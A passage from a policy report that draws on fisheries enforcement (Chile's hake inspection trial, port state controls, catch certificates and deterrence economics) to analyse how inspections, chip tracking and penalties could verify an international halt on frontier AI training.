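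Here *v* is the gain from selling, *Ω* the fine, *E* the vendor's estimate of the chance of a visit that day, *g* the chance that hiding the fish defeats the inspection, and *c* the cost of hiding it. After *Y* visits in *t* − 1 days, the estimate is

*E* = (*α*₀ + *Y*) ÷ (*α*₀ + *α*₁ + *t* − 1)

The two *α* terms represent what the vendor believed beforehand. If they are large, changing the vendor's mind takes many visits. The value of *g* also rises with *Y*, up to some ceiling, because the vendor gets better at hiding.

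Suppose a day's hake brings in $20, hiding it costs $2 and the fine is $200. Only the fine comes from the trial.

| | Expected chance of a visit | Chance that hiding works | Selling openly | Selling secretly | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the inspections | 5% | 0% | +$10 | +$8 | Sell openly |
| After a few visits | 20% | 10% | −$20 | −$18 | Stop selling |
| After many visits | 25% | 70% | −$30 | +$3 | Sell secretly |

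The vendor stops selling after a few visits but starts again later, even though the risk of a visit has gone up. A regulator who measured sales before the vendor started again would wrongly conclude that the policy had worked.

Eventually the vendor knows the true visit rate and has learned every trick that works. From then on, only a high enough visit rate prevents sales, and the rate has to exceed

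(*v* − *c*) ÷ (*Ω*(1 − *ḡ*))

where *ḡ* is the ceiling on *g*. With the numbers above, officers would have to come on more than 30 percent of days. If they searched coolers properly and cut the chance of escape from 70 to 20 percent, 11 percent of days would be enough. A better search would therefore do as much as nearly tripling the number of visits.

Under the same formula, frequent visits work better in the long run. In the economists' simulation, they do worse than infrequent ones only between about the 12th and 24th periods, while vendors are learning. The trial lasted one month, so it may have caught vendors at that stage. It also covered small sellers, and the shoppers recorded whether a stall had hake, not how much. The economists did not preregister their tests of the learning model, which makes it easier for the model to fit by chance. The comparison between fixed and changing days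 is the most reliable result, because it comes from the randomization and doesn't depend on the model.

In the model, even varying the days of visits isn't always best. Suppose officers can visit one market on 40 percent of days, and must visit a market on more than 30 percent of days to deter sales there. Splitting the visits evenly between two markets gives each 20 percent and deters nobody, while sending every officer to one market stops sales there. That would save some hake, but it would do nothing for a halt on training, because an operator would use the data center that inspectors left alone. An inspectorate with too few people would do better with fewer sites to inspect. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows for this, since its technical body could order a country to move its chips into a smaller number of monitored buildings.

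Data center operators would probably learn inspectors' routines faster than fish vendors, because they have engineers and lawyers who can record which halls the inspectors entered, how many serial numbers they checked and when they left. Inspectors should therefore vary what they check as well as the date. A government will want the procedures in writing before it lets foreign inspectors in, but the written rules can list every check inspectors may carry out and leave the choice on the day to a random draw.

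An inspectorate would also need to test its inspectors secretly, because its records don't show the violations they miss. It could arrange with some owners to stage harmless mock violations, such as unlisted chips in a rack, and count how many the inspectors found.

### Resident inspectors and seals

Inspectors could also stay on site instead of visiting. The draft treaty provides for continuous verification at every declared site, which could include inspectors in the building. Scher and colleagues point out that this is normal in some industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses may not operate unless a government inspector is present.

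Resident inspectors avoid the timing problem but are expensive. Keeping one post occupied day and night takes about five people, so one post at each of 200 sites would require about 1,000 inspectors, several times as many as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. The operator also has constant opportunities to learn residents' habits, and residents may start to ignore violations, as some of the Japanese observers on Soviet whaling ships did. Residents make most sense at the largest sites, where a forbidden run could finish within days. They should be rotated often, and a separate team should still make unannounced visits.

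Chips that the owner has had to switch off because inspectors can't verify their work need less attention. Under the draft, inspectors or approved devices must keep confirming that these chips are off. Inspectors would count the chips and put numbered seals on the switches and cabinets. On later visits, they would check that each seal was intact and had the right number. The IAEA does this on a large scale, with more than 23,000 seals, over 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors in nuclear facilities around the world.

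A seal can show that someone opened a cabinet but can't stop them, so inspectors have to check it before a forbidden run could finish. Monthly checks are slightly too slow for a thousand H100s, which could finish one in 29 days. Ten thousand could finish in three days, so their seals would have to report electronically or be watched by camera.

### The chance of reaching a violator

Most sites would be too small to justify residents and would depend on occasional visits. Suppose a country has 200 registered sites, one of which is breaking the rules, and inspectors choose 20 at random each month. The violator has a 10 percent chance of a visit in any month. The chance of at least one visit in *m* months is

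1 − (1 − 20 ÷ 200)ᵐ

which comes to 47 percent over six months. To reach 90 percent in that time, inspectors would have to visit 64 sites a month.

Inspectors could raise this chance without extra staff by visiting every site once before returning to any. In six months they would reach 120 different sites, and the chance would rise to 60 percent. But an operator who had just been inspected would know that nobody was coming back for months, much like a vendor whose market the officers had finished with. Each month's draw should therefore include every site, including those just visited.

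Inspectors also have to recognize a violation when they visit. If they did so only a third of the time, roughly as Chile's officers seem to have done, the chance of detecting a violation within six months would fall from 47 to 18 percent. If they did so 90 percent of the time, the chance would be 43 percent. Inspectors who recognized only a third of violations would have to visit 54 sites a month instead of 20 to reach the same 43 percent. Better training and equipment would probably cost less than the extra visits.

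Speed matters more for a halt than for a fishery. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, cites the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze's standard that verification should "detect such violation in time to respond effectively." Random visits on this scale don't meet that standard, because inspectors have only about a 10 percent chance of arriving during a month-long run. Later visits can still uncover the run if the site has kept tamper-proof records of its work, but by then the model exists. The main benefit random visits can offer here is deterrence. Mittelsteadt, who was writing about military AI systems, notes that verification can discourage cheating by leaving a violator unsure of getting away with it.

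Inspectors could improve their chances by going more often to sites that seem risky, such as those with unexplained power use or a recent change of owner. Suppose they put 40 sites on a high-risk list and visit 12 of them each month, leaving 8 visits for the other 160 sites. A violator on the list has an 88 percent chance of a visit within six months, and a violator off the list has a 26 percent chance. The overall result depends on how good the list is:

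| Chance that the violator is on the list | All sites equally likely | More visits to listed sites |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 47% | 64% |
| 33% | 47% | 47% |
| 20%, no better than guessing | 47% | 39% |
| 0%, because the operator knows how to stay off it | 47% | 26% |

The list is worth using only if it includes the violator at least a third of the time. It also makes inspections more predictable, and keeping it secret only partly prevents this. An operator who knew the two visit rates and had gone six months without an inspection could be 96 percent sure of being off the list. The inspectorate can limit this problem by changing the criteria often and adding some sites at random, although the random additions use up some of the visits that the list was meant to direct. If violators could choose any site and always knew the visit rates, giving every site the same chance of inspection would be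 the best policy.

### What inspectors may see

Owners will accept surprise visits more readily if inspectors can't take their secrets. Mittelsteadt suggests dividing a system into "verification zones," which inspectors may examine fully, and "quarantine zones," which they may not enter. Inspectors assume the worst about anything in a quarantine zone. Mittelsteadt had weapons such as drones in mind, where inspectors might examine the firing controls but not the operating system.

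In a data center, the open zone could cover the racks, power supply, network cables and seals, and the closed zone could cover the models and customer data. Inspectors would have to presume that any chips in a closed room are training a forbidden model, unless meters and network limits at the room's boundary rule that out. Otherwise the closed zone would be the obvious place for a forbidden run.

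An ordinary visit might then go as follows:

1. The inspectorate draws the site and the checks on the same day. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any declared site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.
2. Inspectors count the chips in a few racks of their choice and compare the serial numbers with the register.
3. They read the seals and meters, look for new cables or rooms, and select some past jobs for re-running.
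4. They interview a few employees separately. Baker and colleagues expect interviews to expose some inconsistencies, but warn that the method depends on how well people lie.
5. They report only what bears on the treaty. For monitored training runs, the draft already forbids them to take data or storage devices away.

The draft would relax these rules for sites that matter to national security. Foreign inspectors might get less physical access there and leave more of the work to automatic equipment. Scher and colleagues reason that militaries and intelligence agencies won't join otherwise, but concede that other countries may consider the exception unfair. A bigger problem is that a government planning to cheat would choose these sites, as vendors chose the markets that officers didn't visit.

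Arms control offers a partial solution for military data centers. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of certain former missile factories for 13 years. They could weigh departing vehicles and X-ray some of them, but could not enter the factories. Inspectors at the gate of a military data center could confirm that no chips went in or out, and meter the power if the meters were outside. They would learn little about what the chips were computing, so the AI treaty should limit how many chips such sites may hold.

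### Why nobody asks for challenge inspections

Random visits cover only registered sites, so a government that suspects a hidden data center in another country needs a challenge inspection. Scher and colleagues base their version of these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member request an inspection of any place in another member's territory. But by 2021, 24 years after the convention came into force, no government had requested one.

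Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carried out more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries between 1997 and mid-2014, according to the American Chemical Society. These were routine visits to check what governments had declared. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention in its early years but never requested a challenge inspection. In April 2018 it led missile strikes on sites linked to Syria's chemical weapons. According to *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020), Paul Walker of the environmental group Green Cross International asked why Washington had not used a challenge inspection if it knew so much about the sites. After the strikes, the Pentagon acknowledged that Syria had probably kept some ability to attack again.

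No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, probably for political reasons. The voting rule can't be the explanation, because it favors the accuser. The OPCW's Executive Council can block an inspection only by a three-quarters majority (NTI, *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*). But a government that names a site reveals something about its spies or satellites. If inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the evidence is gone, the accused looks innocent and the accuser looks foolish. The accused may also demand an inspection in return. And because there has never been a request, the first would be a much graver accusation than the convention intended. The Arms Control Association (2021), a Washington nonprofit, urged members to "establish a precedent for challenge inspections."

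The draft treaty improves on the convention in some ways. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the decision. In the meantime, officials from another country could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. There would already be lists of inspectors acceptable to both sides. A day is still enough time to stop a run and delete files, but it would be hard to remove a thousand chips unseen.

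The draft's voting rule, however, is much worse than the convention's. A challenge inspection would need the consensus of an executive council that at first consists only of the United States and China, so each could veto any inspection on its own soil. This defeats the purpose, because these two governments are the most capable of a secret run. Under the convention's rule, blocking an inspection would take a three-quarters majority, which in a council of two means both members.

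The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. That might be enough to follow up good leads, but not to search without them. At that rate, inspectors would need more than 5,000 years to visit every American building whose cooling equipment could belong to a site with 1,000 H100s.

Governments might use their quota of inspections if requesting one didn't imply an accusation. The treaty could let each side make a fixed number of visits a year without justifying them, on the understanding that it would use them all. Inspectors would visit some sites of no interest, which would help conceal what the requesting government knew about the others. Nuclear inspections became routine in a similar way under the START I treaty, with hundreds of visits in the first few years.

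Each of these schedules needs funding, and governments can weaken an inspectorate by withholding it. In November 2026 the OPCW's new head told members that the organization was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its share. It might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). The draft treaty's inspectorate would be even more vulnerable to missed payments, because its regular budget would come only from members of the executive council. Washington and Beijing should have to pay at least a year in advance, so that neither could cancel the next round of visits by withholding a payment.

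## Controls at ports and in the chip supply chain

An inspection needs the consent of the government that controls the site, and no government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty. Port officials have an easier time because a fishing vessel must eventually unload its catch and refuel, and once it reaches a port, the local government can act without asking the flag state. Chip makers have similar leverage over data center operators, who can buy advanced chips from only a few companies.

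### How a port state deals with a foreign vessel

The main treaty on port controls is the Port State Measures Agreement (PSMA), which the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) brokered. Governments approved it in 2009, and it took effect on June 5, 2016. The treaty text, annexed to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 20 June 2011* (2011), sets out five steps:

1. The vessel requests entry in advance and sends details of its identity, permits and catch. Countries ask for anything from no notice to a week, and the average is 59 hours, according to FAO's *Results of the 2024 questionnaire for the review and assessment* (2025).
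2. Officials check the details against other records, including regional fisheries bodies' lists of known offenders. If they have sufficient proof of illegal fishing, such as a listing, they must refuse entry or admit the vessel only to inspect it and take equally effective action.
3. Officials inspect some of the vessels that enter, giving priority to those that ports have already turned away and those that other governments have asked about. They compare the ship's markings with its papers and examine the nets and the fish.
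4. If the vessel has no valid permit, or officials have reasonable grounds to suspect illegal fishing, it may not unload or process fish, refuel, take on supplies or use a dry dock. There are exceptions for emergencies and for scrapping the ship.
5. The port state sends its findings to the flag state and, where relevant, to coastal states, regional bodies and the captain's home country. If the evidence is clear, the flag state must investigate.

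The agreement also addresses flag states that do nothing, whose inaction protects their ships on the high seas. A port state can ask the flag state to confirm that the crew caught the fish under the regional body's rules. If no confirmation arrives within a reasonable time, the vessel may not unload.

By September 2026 the agreement had 86 parties, covering almost three-quarters of coastal states, according to Maritimafrica's *FAO Members celebrate 10th anniversary of landmark fisheries treaty*. The European Union counts as one party. The newest party is Moldova, where the agreement took effect in May, according to *Republic of Moldova joins global FAO treaty against illegal and unregulated fishing* (2026), from Moldova's Ministry of Agriculture and Food Industry. FAO's *Parties to the PSMA* does not list India, Brazil, Argentina, Malaysia, Singapore or Taiwan. Taiwan has the world's second-largest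 distant-water fleet, but most governments don't recognize it as a state.

Another gap is that the agreement covers only foreign vessels. Pew Charitable Trusts' *U.N. Meeting an Opportunity to Strengthen Efforts to Curb IUU Fishing* suggests that countries extend risk-based inspections to their own vessels and to those arriving from unregulated waters, such as many high-seas squid grounds.

### Whether port controls work

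The agreement's own statistics are weak evidence because the parties assess themselves. Of the 61 parties that answered FAO's 2024 questionnaire, 83 percent had rules for refusing entry to offenders, but only about 12 parties (24 percent of those with rules) had ever used them. The share of foreign vessels inspected ranged from 12 percent in Europe to 93 percent in the southwest Pacific. Only 61 percent of parties said they sent inspection results to the flag state, although the agreement requires this after every inspection. The parties also reported 22,198 inspections a year but only 12,617 port entries, mainly because some did not report their entries.

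The low number of refusals could mean that offenders stay away or that officials let them in. Studies of ship movements reviewed by Le Billon and colleagues suggest that some offenders stay away. Vessels from states with weak controls on corruption are disproportionately linked to illegal fishing. They seldom visit countries that have ratified the agreement, and their port stays are shorter. Illegal vessels are more likely to dock at "ports of convenience", which are free ports or ports in countries with more corruption and ineffective catch inspections. The toothfish fleet had earlier done the same when it left Port Louis and Walvis Bay for Asian ports.

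Other crews get rid of the evidence before they dock. Suspected vessels are more likely to visit strictly inspected ports after meeting a refrigerated cargo ship at sea, so they have probably already transferred any illegal catch. High-risk cargo ships tend to visit ports with little monitoring.

None of these findings comes from comparing illegal fishing before and after the agreement. Estimates of the world's unreported catch have fallen since the mid-1990s, but the decline began about 20 years before the agreement took effect. Le Billon and colleagues call for more research on how well stronger port controls work. They also see some benefit in diversion, because a long voyage to a corrupt port makes illegal fishing more expensive. The added expense helps a fish stock because some crews will decide the trip isn't worth it. It would help a halt on AI training much less, because a government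 that wanted a forbidden model would probably pay the extra cost.

### Certificates that travel with the fish

Catch certificates extend control from the ship to its cargo. CCAMLR, the regional body for Antarctic waters, introduced them for toothfish in 2000. The captain records how much the crew caught and where, the flag state confirms the entry, and a port official checks the landed weight. Each internationally traded shipment then carries a certificate, and participating countries refuse toothfish without one. An owner who lands toothfish at a lax port therefore still has trouble selling it in the best markets.

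The scheme gave crews a reason to lie about where they had fished. In the early 2000s, certificates attributed large catches to part of the western Indian Ocean, just outside CCAMLR's waters. CCAMLR's scientists didn't believe so many toothfish came from there. Some certificates were forgeries, but a genuine one could contain a false location if the flag state signed it without checking. CCAMLR later moved the scheme to an electronic system, which makes forgery harder, but a flag state can still sign without checking the ship's position.

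Certificates for fish are also weak because one ton of a species looks like any other. Le Billon and colleagues describe sellers mixing illegal fish with legal fish and landing batches in several ports to stay within a quota. AI chips are easier to certify because each has its own serial number and many can sign a message with a secret key. If two buyers reported the same chip, the inspectorate would know one of the reports was false.

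### Following a chip from the factory

Scher and Thiergart think verifiers should rely more on tracking chips than on searching for data centers, partly because the supply chain is narrow. Its bottlenecks include processors, high-bandwidth memory, lithography machines and packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Koopmanschap and Barten report that TSMC dominates the packaging method used for frontier AI chips and that no other company can match its scale and yield. They would track every new chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation, presume any transfer outside the system is forbidden, and stop production at any factory inspectors can't monitor. They consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today.

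China's experience shows how much a shortage of one component can limit production. Epoch AI estimates that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory will keep Huawei's output of AI computing capacity in 2026 below 4 percent of Nvidia's. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even that would be a lot under a strict halt. For every 10 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia makes, Huawei would make 100,000, a hundred times as many as a forbidden run needs. Inspectors would therefore have to work in Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones. A treaty would also need some way to bind TSMC even if Taiwan couldn't sign. Several fisheries bodies include Taiwan by admitting it as a "fishing entity."

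The port procedure translates quite well into rules for chip sales:

| Step | At a port | For new chips |
|---|---|---|
| Advance request | The captain reports the ship's identity, permits and catch | The buyer names the site, beneficial owner and tenants before the chips leave the factory |
| Check for past offenses | Officials consult lists of illegal vessels | The inspectorate checks the buyer against the register and past violations |
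| Another government's confirmation | The flag state vouches for the catch | The host government confirms the site and agrees to inspections |
| Refusal | No landing, fuel or repairs | No chips, spare parts or software support |
| Notice to others | The port state informs other governments | The inspectorate informs every chip maker, server builder and reseller |

Chips are easiest to lose track of between the factory and the data center. Some buyers deal directly with Nvidia or with server builders such as Dell and Super Micro. The rest go through distributors, who sell to a large and scattered network of resellers. Avellar and Grunewald describe how auditors could pick chips at random and trace each one through invoices, customs filings, carriers' tracking data and warehouse receipts. They rate this method's effectiveness as low because smugglers can forge documents and hide behind shell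 companies. Under current US law, Nvidia and the server builders aren't responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on unless they know of a planned diversion, though they aren't allowed to deliberately avoid finding out.

A halt needs a stricter rule, under which the seller stays responsible for each chip until it sends a signed reply from its registered site. Sellers would then have a reason to avoid doubtful resellers. The inspectorate could also check the totals with a simple sum:

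missing chips = chips made − chips at registered sites − chips in transit or storage − chips destroyed

Fisheries regulators can't do this because nobody knows how many fish were in the sea to begin with.

### Spare parts and software

Ports can deny vessels fuel and repairs as well as a place to unload. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that companies that violate chip controls could similarly lose access to chip-design software and to updates for the chips' built-in software.

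Withholding replacement chips and software updates would do little to stop a run at a hidden site. At the annual replacement rate of 0.45 percent that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a site with 1,000 H100s would need four or five new chips a year. A run at the draft treaty's ceiling takes 29 days, and the chance of at least one chip failing in that time would be about 30 percent. Working chips can also finish a run without a software update. Withholding support would matter more to a company that wanted to stay in business for years.

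If chips stopped working unless their owner regularly renewed a license, each renewal would work like a fishing vessel's port call, because the inspectorate could refuse it if the chip was missing from its registered site. Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include a version of this, in which the chip's built-in software checks the license without an internet connection. To interrupt a training run, the licenses would have to expire in well under a month for a run on 1,000 H100s, and in less than three days for one on 10,000. Most chips already in use have no such lock, and an owner who meant to cheat could decline the update that added one.

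### The record of chip export controls

The closest test of supply control is the US effort to keep advanced AI chips out of China, which began in October 2022. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that these controls rely on an ability to verify buyers and uses after the sale but don't provide it.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and a third of China's.

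Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. First, it added up the chips reported missing in indictments and the news, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of Chinese resellers by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000. The biggest unknown in the first method is the share of smuggling that gets detected. Epoch AI assumes about 25 percent, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent.

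Other estimates are similar, including the newsletter ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. But ChinaTalk's estimate and Epoch AI's reseller calculation both build on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The stock that sellers claimed implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable.

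Trade statistics give a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. Countries often record the same trade differently for innocent reasons, but a gap this large deserves an investigation. An inspectorate could run this comparison every month.

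Two cases account for almost 90 percent of the missing capacity in Epoch AI's list:

| Case | Chips allegedly diverted or missing | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Three men linked to Super Micro | $2.5 billion of hardware, about 141,000 H100-equivalents | Indicted in 2026 |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips, or 111,000 H100-equivalents | Indictment of an executive accused of acting on its behalf, unsealed in December 2026 |
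| Hao Global | 1,776 H100-equivalents | Plea deal |
| Owner of Earthmade Computer, California | More than $300 million of servers | Arrested in October 2026 |

Most of this remains unproven. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers in the Super Micro scheme reached China, but the indictment explicitly mentions only $510 million worth that did. The Megaspeed figure comes from comparing the company's imports of at least 136,000 chips with the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites. Scripps News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that the new indictment accuses a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring to divert servers to China on Megaspeed's behalf. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the Earthmade case, which came too late to be included in Epoch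 AI's list.

Better checks before delivery might have caught the largest case. Prosecutors say the company that bought the Super Micro servers lacked the capacity to store or use so many. That much hardware would need roughly 100 megawatts, so a seller who asked for the buyer's electricity contract could have noticed the problem. Port officials similarly ask for a ship's permits before it arrives.

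Small diversions are harder to notice. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth only $13.4 million in total, that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, bundled into much larger contracts.

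Some of the countries on these routes could act as port states do. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 the US government was asking Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. Malaysia's trade minister at the time said the Americans wanted to be sure that servers didn't "suddenly move to another ship." But Malaysia still lacked proper records of its chip customers in late 2026, and it has not joined the port agreement or any treaty on chips.

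Slow detection is the most serious problem for a halt. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on authorizing chips over mobile networks, notes that investigators reconstructed recent smuggling cases from shipping and payment records months or years later. In one California case, the alleged exports ran from October 2022 to July 2025. A thousand smuggled H100s could have completed about 35 forbidden runs in that time.

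### How far the comparison goes

If the United States and China both joined a halt, smugglers should move fewer chips than they do under export controls. Selling smuggled chips is legal in China, so American officials get no help at the destination. Under a treaty, Chinese police and customs officers would look for the same chips, unless their government decided to cheat.

The improvement would have to be more than a hundredfold, though. Suppose factories make 10 million H100-equivalents a year, which is less than they make now. If 3 percent went missing, that would be 300,000, enough for 300 hidden sites with 1,000 H100s each. Cutting the losses a hundredfold would still leave enough for three sites. A stop to production, which Koopmanschap and Barten treat as a last resort, therefore looks more likely to be needed than they suggest. Six of the eight proposals they reviewed would track chip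 production, but only two include measures to detect illegal trade in chips.

Controls on chip supply are much harder to evade than controls at ports. If one port turns a fishing vessel away, the captain can try another, and about a quarter of coastal states are outside the Port State Measures Agreement. A buyer refused by TSMC and its customers can get comparable chips only from someone who already owns them.

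Fishing vessels return to port repeatedly, which gives inspectors many chances to catch them. If each port call carried an independent 10 percent chance of exposing an illegal catch, a ship that landed fish 12 times would have a 72 percent chance of being caught at least once. A chip goes through a checkpoint once and then works for years. Smugglers may need many shipments to fill a hidden site, which also gives inspectors more chances, but if they stopped only one shipment in ten, the buyer could make up the loss by ordering a few more chips. A seizure is more useful if it leads investigators to the other shipments. Epoch AI similarly notes that catching a repeat smuggler can reveal earlier deals.

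The product of a training run is also much easier to move than a catch of fish. In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, trained AI models on Nvidia chips there and planned to take the models home, so no chips had to cross a border (Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal). Engineers could also send a finished model over the internet. At one gigabit per second, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take a little over two hours to transfer, and customs searches of shipping containers would not detect it.

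### Chips already sold

Supply controls have the least effect on chips that people already have, and waiting for those chips to fail would take far too long. At a failure rate of 0.45 percent a year, about 96 percent would still work after a decade, though older chips may fail faster. Meanwhile, better algorithms would let the remaining chips do more with the same number of operations.

Controls on new chips would still stop the hidden stock from growing and prevent operators from replacing old chips with faster ones. Resale needs the same controls as the original sale. Otherwise, the tens of millions of H100-equivalents already in data centers would become the obvious source for buyers who were refused new chips.

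The number of chips outside the system depends mostly on when tracking begins. The world's AI computing capacity may have more than doubled between the end of 2025 and July 2026. If manufacturers had recorded the serial number and destination of every chip from January 2026, inspectors could already check the history of more than half of that capacity. Governments can require such records without a treaty. Each year of delay adds millions of chips that inspectors would later have to trace.

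## Setting the chance of detection and the penalty

Trackers, searches, inspections and supply controls each give an inspectorate some chance of catching a violator, but none guarantees it. A treaty therefore also has to ensure that cheating isn't worth the risk. Fisheries economists have a simple rule for working out when that is the case, and surveys of fishing crews show how well the rule predicts what people do.

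### When illegal fishing pays

Sumaila, Alder and Keith (2006), in *Global scope and economics of illegal fishing*, compare what a crew can expect to earn from illegal fishing with what it can expect to pay. Let *p* be the chance that officials catch the vessel, *V* the value of the catch, *C* the cost of running the ship and *F* the fine. Cheating stops paying when

*pF* + *C* ≥ (1 − *p*)*V*

The catch counts for only 1 − *p* of its value because officials usually confiscate it. The price of the ship doesn't appear, since the owner has already spent that money.

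One of their cases is a ship with 200 tonnes of Patagonian toothfish worth $2.2 million. Running the ship cost about $1.53 million, and the fine was $100,000. With a 20 percent chance of getting caught, the owner could expect $1.76 million from the fish against $1.55 million in costs and fines, so cheating paid. To remove the profit, the fine had to be

(0.8 × $2.2 million − $1.53 million) ÷ 0.2 ≈ $1.13 million

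or about 11 times as large. At a 10 percent chance it would have to be 45 times as large, and at 5 percent 111 times. A lower chance of detection helps the owner twice, because the fine comes less often and the crew keeps the fish more often.

Across all 16 cases, fines would have to rise an average of 24-fold if the chance of detection were 20 percent, 74-fold at 10 percent and 173-fold at 5 percent. One extreme case inflates the 20 percent average. In that case, a Russian fine of $690 for a halibut catch worth about $119,000 would have to rise 185-fold. Without it, the average is 13-fold, and the median of all 16 cases is about 6-fold.

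The bigger weakness is that Sumaila and colleagues had no data on the chance of detection and assumed values for it, though they suspect the real chance is often well below 20 percent. They also had data only from published cases, which may overrepresent large fines. Their multiples are therefore a poor estimate of how far fines worldwide fall short, but they show how steeply the fine needed for deterrence rises as the chance of detection falls.

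In the toothfish case, running costs took up 70 percent of the value of the catch. Confiscating the catch would therefore make a trip unprofitable once the chance of getting caught passed about 30 percent, even without a fine.

### Why most crews comply anyway

Most fishers comply with regulations, although this rule implies that most should cheat. *Blue Water Crime* (Kuperan and Sutinen, 1998) puts the typical chance of getting caught below 1 percent and normal compliance at 50 to 90 percent. In the late 1980s, frequent violators in the groundfish fishery off New England took in about $15,000 a trip by fishing in closed areas and using illegal nets. *Blue Water Crime and Conservation* (Sutinen) puts the expected fine at $200 to $400. At a 1 percent chance of getting caught, a fine would have had to be about $1.5 million to deter them, and courts rarely impose penalties so far out of proportion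 to the offense.

Two other New England surveys from the same period suggest that detection explains only part of the difference between fisheries:

| | Massachusetts lobster | Rhode Island clams |
|---|---|---|
| Fishers who often break the rules | 12% | 10% |
| Chance of a sanction for one violation | 1 in 10,000 | Less than 1 in 100 |
| Chance that a frequent violator faces at least one sanction a year | 1 in 100 | 1 in 3 |
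| Illegal gains as a share of landings | 6% | 5% |

The yearly risk was about 30 times higher for clam diggers, but nearly as many of them were frequent violators. The two fisheries differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough. Sutinen reports that both surveys supported the deterrence theory.

Deterrence depends on the risk people perceive. Canadian researchers had asked commercial fishers how likely they thought detection and punishment were, and Furlong (1991), in *The Deterrent Effect of Regulatory Enforcement in the Fishery*, used this approach to test how violation rates varied with the perceived risk of a sanction. After a 1985 workshop on the Canadian work, American officials embraced the theory and government lawyers began calculating the fines needed to deter violations. An AI inspectorate should publicize the violations it catches, because enforcement that other developers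 don't know about would not deter them.

Kuperan and Sutinen went further in separating the possible motives. They arranged interviews with 318 trawler fishers in Malaysia, where the law banned trawlers from a coastal zone. About three-quarters admitted fishing there.

The fishers' estimates of their chance of being caught and convicted helped explain how many days they broke the rule, but not whether they broke it at all. The size of that effect is very uncertain, because it was 11 times larger with one measure of risk than with another. The extra money they could make inshore, their moral reasoning and the number of other fishers they believed were cheating all mattered consistently.

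The findings on legitimacy, meaning whether fishers considered the rule and its enforcement fair, were mixed. Fishers who thought the authorities had considered their views spent fewer days in the closed zone, but those who thought the government was right to impose the ban violated it more. Kuperan and Sutinen suggest that a violator may welcome a rule that keeps competitors out. These are correlations in self-reported data, so they can't show what would happen if a regulator changed one factor.

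Other surveys also find that several motives affect compliance. In *Regulatory Compliance in Lake Victoria Fisheries*, Eggert and Lokina found that the risk of detection and punishment affected both whether Tanzanian fishers cheated and how often, but a small group did not react to it. *Enforcement and compliance with fisheries regulations in Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines* concludes that deterrence only partly explains compliance.

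There is less evidence on the size of penalties. The Malaysian models do not include it, and 38 percent of the fishers gave no estimate of the penalty they expected. Chile's hake trial varied the inspections but kept the fine at $200. According to *Certainty of Punishment*, general crime statistics suggest that raising the chance of punishment deters more than raising its severity, while laboratory experiments suggest the opposite.

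Indonesia's campaign of the mid-2010s doesn't settle the question either, because it raised the chance of detection and the penalty at once. Expelling foreign fleets also made violations easier to recognize, since officers no longer had to check which foreign boats had permission. The expulsion resembles a ban on possessing unregistered chips, and it may have helped as much as the famous sinking of boats.

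Sutinen sorts fishers into three groups. About 10 to 20 percent cheat whenever they can, a similar share almost never cheat, and the other 60 to 80 percent comply as long as the authorities control the frequent violators. AI companies might behave similarly, since many executives say they would slow down if their rivals did. If so, an inspectorate would need to show companies that their competitors were complying.

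### Who decides that someone has cheated

A penalty requires someone to rule that a violation took place. Regional fisheries bodies often do this by putting a ship on a list of offenders. A member submits evidence, the flag state can respond, a committee proposes a list, and the full membership adopts it. Ports can then refuse the ship.

CCAMLR, which manages fishing in Antarctic waters, decides by consensus, so one member can keep a ship off its list of illegal fishing vessels. In 2020, Russia blocked the listing of the *Palmer*, a Russian vessel that a New Zealand patrol aircraft had photographed in waters closed to fishing. Russia produced tracking data that placed the ship elsewhere.

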